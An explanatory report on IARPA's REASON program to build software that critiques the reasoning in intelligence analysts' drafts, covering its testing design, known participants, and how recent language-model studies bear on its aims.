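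Reports are hard to rate consistently even on the other standards. *Better Together* describes an experiment in which 15 raters scored 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using criteria from Directive 203. The raters had general training and had calibrated their scoring, but the reliability of their individual ratings was poor. It was good to excellent when ratings were combined. The paper recommends at least three raters per report, on the grounds that real problems will be harder than those in the experiment.

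Averaging several raters' scores reduces random noise. Suppose that real differences between reports cause 40 percent of the variation in one rater's scores and the rest is noise. Averaging three raters cuts the noise from 60 parts to 20, so real differences account for 40 parts out of 60, or 67 percent. With 15 raters the figure is 91 percent. But averaging only reduces errors that differ from rater to rater, so if all the raters are impressed by elegant prose, the average score will still be biased toward it.

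One bidder doubted that the exam would produce enough reports to distinguish people who had the software from a control group. IARPA answered that individuals, not teams, would do the work, and left the number of reports to the test plan. The doubt was reasonable, because by a common rule of thumb an experiment needs about 16/d² reports in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of d standard deviations. Detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation would take 64 reports per group, and detecting a quarter, IARPA's target for the first phase of CREATE, would take 256.

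Testing a single system with 64 reports in each of two groups and three raters per report would require 384 readings. Having each participant write some reports with the software and some without could reduce that number. But CREATE's main trial failed because participants quit, so recruiting and keeping enough people would still be a concern.

The result also depends on what software the control group uses. It is easier to outperform people with no software than people with a good search engine, and IARPA's answers do not make clear which the control group would have.

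### Testing on classified documents

The systems eventually have to work on classified material, but IARPA requires all the performers' research to be unclassified. The test team therefore runs the systems on classified documents itself. Each performer delivers its software in a container, a package that includes everything the program needs to run. The software may not use anything outside the test environment.

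Several bidders asked whether they could use ChatGPT or GPT-4 through an outside service. This rule doesn't allow that, which makes sense for a tool that reads secret drafts, because each request would send part of a draft to a company's computers. IARPA allows open models such as LLaMA, which performers can run themselves, and commercial models if the performer has the rights and can put the model in the container.

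The test team can also retrain the systems on classified data, using scripts that the performers supply, within limits on time and computing resources. IARPA would not tell bidders how large the classified collection is or what it contains. Performers have to design a training process that runs without their help on documents they will never see.

The research teams get detailed results from the unclassified tests but only a summary from the classified ones. IARPA promised that the summary would be useful enough to act on, but even team members with security clearances get nothing more. If a system does well on news articles and badly on intelligence reports, its developers will have to work out the cause without seeing those reports.

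## Who takes part in REASON, and what results are public?

Only one funded team, a group based at the University of Pennsylvania, has publicly identified itself. IARPA has not named the other funded teams or the test team on its program page, and no test results are public. General-purpose language models can now do much of what IARPA wanted REASON's systems to do, which changes what the program can still contribute.

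### The Pennsylvania team

The evidence for this team is an undated job ad that Lyle Ungar, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, posted on Corpora, a mailing list for researchers who work with language data. The team wanted a postdoctoral researcher for its work under REASON. The ad names two colleagues, Chris Callison-Burch and Mark Yatskar. It also mentions a large international team of computer scientists and subject specialists but doesn't name them.

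Ungar says the team will build "higher-level reasoning structures that then call large language models as functions" for the detailed analysis. In other words, ordinary software splits the job into steps and sends each step to a language model. For the invented draft about Country A and Country B, one call could list the draft's claims. Another could pick out what supports the claim that A's troops are only there for an exercise, and a third could generate other explanations for their presence.

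This design lets developers test each step separately and replace the language model when a better one comes out, which is valuable in a program that lasts several years. But early mistakes carry over into later steps. If a chain has five steps and each is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right 59 percent of the time.

The team's goals closely match IARPA's task areas. The team wants to check whether a report draws on appropriate evidence, overlooks anything important, deals with counterarguments and makes "sound and persuasive" arguments. IARPA had told bidders that a report can be persuasive without being well reasoned, so the team would have to measure the two separately.

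### The other teams and the testers

Pennsylvania probably has counterparts. Before the program opened, DefenseScoop reported that IARPA would likely choose several teams, which would not compete against one another.

IARPA published two lists of organizations interested in REASON, but neither shows who won a contract. The first, on IARPA's program page, links to material from organizations that introduced themselves to potential partners, including Accenture, SRI and the University of Notre Dame. The second, *REASON Teaming Information*, gives contact details for 28 organizations, most of them looking for partners. The University of Pennsylvania isn't on either list (Penn State, which gave a short talk, is a different university).

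The second list does show which skills were scarce. Eighteen of the 28 organizations wanted a partner with expertise in cognitive psychology, but only IBM, Syracuse University and a company called Safe-esteem offered it. Seventeen wanted people with experience in intelligence analysis. Syracuse and George Mason, which both led CREATE teams, were on the list. They wanted help with language processing, which REASON needs far more than CREATE did. There is no public sign that either won a contract.

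Even less is known about the test team. The program's fact sheet (IARPA, 2022) has "TBD" under both performers and testing partners, and no later version with names has turned up. By contrast, for ReSCIND, an IARPA program on cyber defense that focuses on the human attacker, ExecutiveBiz listed five companies that had won awards and four organizations that would do the testing: Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Mitre and the University of Maryland's ARLIS laboratory.

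ARLIS would also be a plausible tester for REASON, since it evaluates AI for the intelligence agencies. Its annual report, ARLIS (2024), does not mention REASON, but it doesn't mention ReSCIND either, so the omission means little. ARLIS's *RISC 2025 Program Report* (2025) lists 35 student projects, including an ODNI-sponsored toolkit for testing AI agents in intelligence and security work. The subject is close to REASON's, but nothing connects the project to the program.

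### Publications and current status

Searches of the web and of preprints (papers posted before journal publication) found no award notice for REASON, and no researcher's CV or paper that names the program as a funder. These searches could easily have missed something, because they don't match exact phrases and researchers sometimes credit IARPA only by contract number. Federal contract databases may also hold award records that web searches don't reach.

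The performers' research is unclassified, and the CREATE teams published their experiments, so secrecy alone would not explain a lack of papers. If REASON's teams have also published, their papers are hard to identify as part of the program.

It is also unclear whether the second phase has begun. A February 2026 version of IARPA's program page does not mention one. If the contracts started in January 2024, for example, the second phase would run from January 2026 to mid-2027 under the planned timetable. But IARPA ended CREATE about a year and a half early, so the timetable is weak evidence that REASON is still running.

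The same page doesn't mention any agency that uses the tools. An agency could be using them without announcing it.

### How language models changed the premise

IARPA last revised its fact sheet on November 16, 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, six days before the call for proposals. IARPA therefore designed REASON just before software that could comment on almost any text became widely available. When Rieber described the tools he had in mind to DefenseScoop, he said that "such technology does not exist".

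For a while, research supported Rieber's view that good automated reports were a long way off. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) found that language models summarized documents well but struggled with in-depth analysis. In one case, a model speculatively linked two people because their names were similar.

By 2026, AI agents could search for sources and write long, polished reports, and researchers were building tests to evaluate them. According to one such study, *DREAM* (2026), failures of analysis often occur in text that is fluent, well structured and coherent on the surface. These failures are harder to catch than the glaring errors Rieber described.

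Rieber also doubted that AI could match expert analysts. Whether it now can is hard to settle because expertise covers so many skills. NSPDI's *Testing Time* (2025), from the University of Virginia, tested how well 13 models recognize, tell apart and describe series of data over time. An analyst needs this skill to notice, for instance, that troop numbers near a border are rising faster than in earlier years. Models that handle only language did worst, and models that also process images did best, though imperfectly. The test is over a year old, so it is weak evidence about the newest models.

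Language models have also made structured analytic techniques easy to run. *Before the Action* (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 988 cases, asking them for plausible hypotheses. Each model answered directly in one setup. In the other, it could choose from 12 analytic techniques, including the analysis of competing hypotheses, and apply them in sequence. The paper describes the effect of the techniques as conditional. Automating the techniques, as IARPA had suggested, therefore no longer needs a research program of its own, though finding out which ones work still takes research.

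### Can AI find the flaw in a fluent report?

Several studies from 2026 test skills that a REASON system needs. None of them is a REASON result.

The experiment in *DREAM* is the most relevant to telling good reasoning from good writing. The researchers chose ten complex questions, on subjects such as policy, and generated two reports on each. One was ordinary, and in the other they planted flaws such as circular arguments and unsupported claims but kept the writing fluent. DREAM's score for reasoning was about 40 percent lower for the flawed reports. The existing measures they tried distinguished the two versions less reliably.

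This is encouraging, because a score based only on style would not have changed. But the experiment used only ten pairs of reports, and the people who planted the flaws also designed the score. An analyst also has just one draft, with no flawless version for comparison. Suppose sound reports score between 50 and 90 points. A serious flaw that lowers a report's score from 90 to 54 would still leave it above the weakest sound report. The score alone would not reveal the flaw or show the analyst which paragraph to fix.

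*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) comes closer to REASON's third task because the researchers looked at written comments. They used reports from security operations centers, where analysts decide whether an alert on a computer network is a real attack. They removed the assumptions and standards behind a judgment from some reports. In others, they kept the observations but deleted the explanation of how these led to the conclusion, or replaced words like "because" and "therefore" with vague phrases. Then they checked whether AI feedback identified these flaws.

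One report described network traffic that could have come from an attack, then dismissed it because that kind of traffic was part of routine operations. One of the AI methods still accepted the report's explanation of the alert, mainly because the report mentioned the devices' roles and known vulnerabilities. The method found the expected topics but missed the gap in reasoning between them. The invented invasion draft has the same weakness, since it treats the troops as harmless because they come every year. A REASON system that only checked for expected topics could miss this too.

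Finding evidence is a separate problem. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) tested whether reasoning models could tell if a sentence supported a scientific claim, contradicted it, or was irrelevant or insufficient. The models tended to fall back on the most common label, which can produce high accuracy. If 80 of 100 sentences are irrelevant, a model that labels them all irrelevant is right 80 percent of the time but finds no evidence. Its F1, averaged over the three labels, is only about 0.30.

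In a 25-year news archive, almost every sentence is irrelevant to any given draft, so the imbalance is much greater. REASON's format helps somewhat, because a system ranks passages and can return the best eight without labeling every sentence. The system still has to identify passages that contradict a judgment, the kind of evidence analysts are most likely to overlook.

Researchers have also started to use AI models to judge reasoning. *DailyReport* (2026) describes a test of search agents in which, after a separate check of the facts, a judge model reads only the analytical parts of a report. The model gives a score of 1 if the argument is coherent and well justified, 0.5 if it has minor gaps, and 0 if it is largely flawed. Scoring reasoning separately from facts is sensible, because an argument can be wrong even if every fact in it is right. But the scale is too coarse to guide a revision,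 because an argument can get 0.5 for either a small logical gap or incomplete discussion, which an analyst would fix in different ways.

Older automatic measures are worse suited to the job. They reward a text for having similar wording or meaning to one written by a person, but a conclusion can use nearly all the same words as this reference and still have its logic backward. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* still uses three of these measures to score longer answers. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* had already warned about the pitfalls of such measures in intelligence analysis and recommended large models as evaluators.

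### What a specialized program can still add

Anyone can now ask a general-purpose model to find weaknesses in a draft, so a fair test would compare analysts using a REASON system with analysts using such a model. The difference between the two groups could be small. Suppose the general model's comments improve reports by 0.4 standard deviations and a REASON system's comments improve them by 0.5. By the rule of thumb for the final exam, it would take about 64 reports per group to show that REASON's comments are better than no comments, and about 1,600 per group to show that they are better than the general model's.

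A specialized system could be worth using if it gave the analyst something easier to check than a list of comments. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this, based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The software breaks documents into claims, evidence, and warrants, which are the often unstated rules that connect the evidence to the claims. It also identifies the support for those rules, limits on the claims, and possible rebuttals.

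In the invasion draft, the claim is that A is unlikely to invade, and part of the evidence is that its troops hold an exercise at the border every year. The warrant is that troops who usually come to the border for an exercise are there for the same reason this time. Writing out the warrant lets the analyst accept the evidence and still question the inference. A language model can propose changes to the argument, but they take effect only if the human accepts them.

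CREATE's Co-Arg also used explicit argument structures, but users had to build them by hand. GroundWork extracts most of the pieces from documents, which removes much of the effort that REASON was meant to avoid. There is still little evidence that it helps. Vink and colleagues tested it with four experts, in consulting, product development, law and immunology, and used an intelligence scenario only to demonstrate the system. The experts did draw a distinction that matters for intelligence work, between the role evidence plays in an argument and its standing, which depends on factors such as its credibility and how recent it is. Curveball's account fitted the argument for mobile weapons plants but had poor standing.

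Other safeguards need only careful instructions. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a test of question answering over intelligence reports, uses a prompt that requires the model to answer only from the excerpts supplied, cite the one that supports each point, and reply that it has insufficient context if the excerpts are not enough. REASON's systems must also cite the corpus and report when they find nothing new, so these features alone no longer justify a separate program.

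General-purpose models may also create a new use for REASON. If analysts start drafting with AI, more drafts will be fluent whether or not they are well reasoned, which will make independent criticism more valuable. But a critic built on the same language model as the drafting tool might not be independent in practice, because it might fail to flag a weak argument for the same reasons that the tool produced it.
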